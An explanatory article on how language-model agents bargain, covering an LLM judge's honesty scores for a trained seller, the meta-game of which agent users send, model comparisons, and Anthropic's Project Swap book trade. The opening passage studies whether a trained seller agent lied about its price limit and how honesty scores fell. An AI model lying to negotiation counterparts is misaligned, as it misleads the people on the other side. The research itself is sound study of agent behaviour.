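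The judge gave this seller a 0, the score for an outright lie about its limit. But the seller's opening message makes no claim about a limit, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues note that the language stayed bland while the offers became more extreme. Unless the seller lied in the second round, the judge seems to have counted an excessive price as dishonesty.

In the experiments that trained only the buyer, the untrained seller's honesty score also fell by about 0.1 in some settings, which is further evidence that the scores depend on more than the speaker's own behaviour. These changes were much smaller than the trained buyer's, so they don't explain away the main result. Rating the messages with the prices removed would show how much of the decline comes from what the models write.

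### Which agent would people choose to send?

Even if developers can train a cooperative agent, a user might prefer one that earns more. *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, a 2025 workshop paper by Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, studies this choice as a meta-game in which each player's only move is to pick an agent to negotiate for it. The researchers estimate the average payoff for each pair of agents and look for equilibria, where no player would earn more by picking a different agent. The agents don't learn from one another.

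In the DeepMind study with five agents, two users who both send the fair agent earn 6.52 points each, but either could earn 6.96 by switching to the self-play learner. If both send the second competitive agent, they earn 5.04 each, but neither can earn more by switching to any of the other four. The choice of agents is therefore itself a prisoner's dilemma, in which self-interested users could abandon the fair agent even though both would be better off keeping it.

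Smithline and colleagues compared nine language model variants with a reinforcement learning agent and simple scripts. They measured welfare, envy-freeness and regret, the amount a player could gain by sending a different agent. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o had the best combination of welfare and fairness and were the hardest to exploit. A rigid script called Tough exposed weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest, but researchers can apply the method to any set of agents.

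*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, a later comparison of more than 30 models across more than 5,000 games, suggests that more capable agents increase the total gain from negotiation but also take more from weaker partners. Two equally strong agents might therefore reach good and fairly even deals, while a strong agent facing a weak one reaches a good deal that mostly benefits its own user.

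Evidence from agents that bargain for real people is still scarce. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about what they like to read. A Claude agent then traded on each person's behalf with the other participants' agents. Anthropic re-ran the markets dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the choice of model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. In Liang and Xu's supply contracts, however, the strongest influence was how patient each agent was instructed to be. Instructions that change how much an agent loses by waiting may have more effect than instructions about how to negotiate.

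The agents in Project Swap traded well, and the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. Participants had ranked ten books, and the agents' rankings agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. If the traded books were typical, an agent that swapped a book for one it considered better would have left its user with a less preferred book about 39% of the time. Two agents can therefore agree on a swap that looks equally good for both sides and still leave one user worse off.
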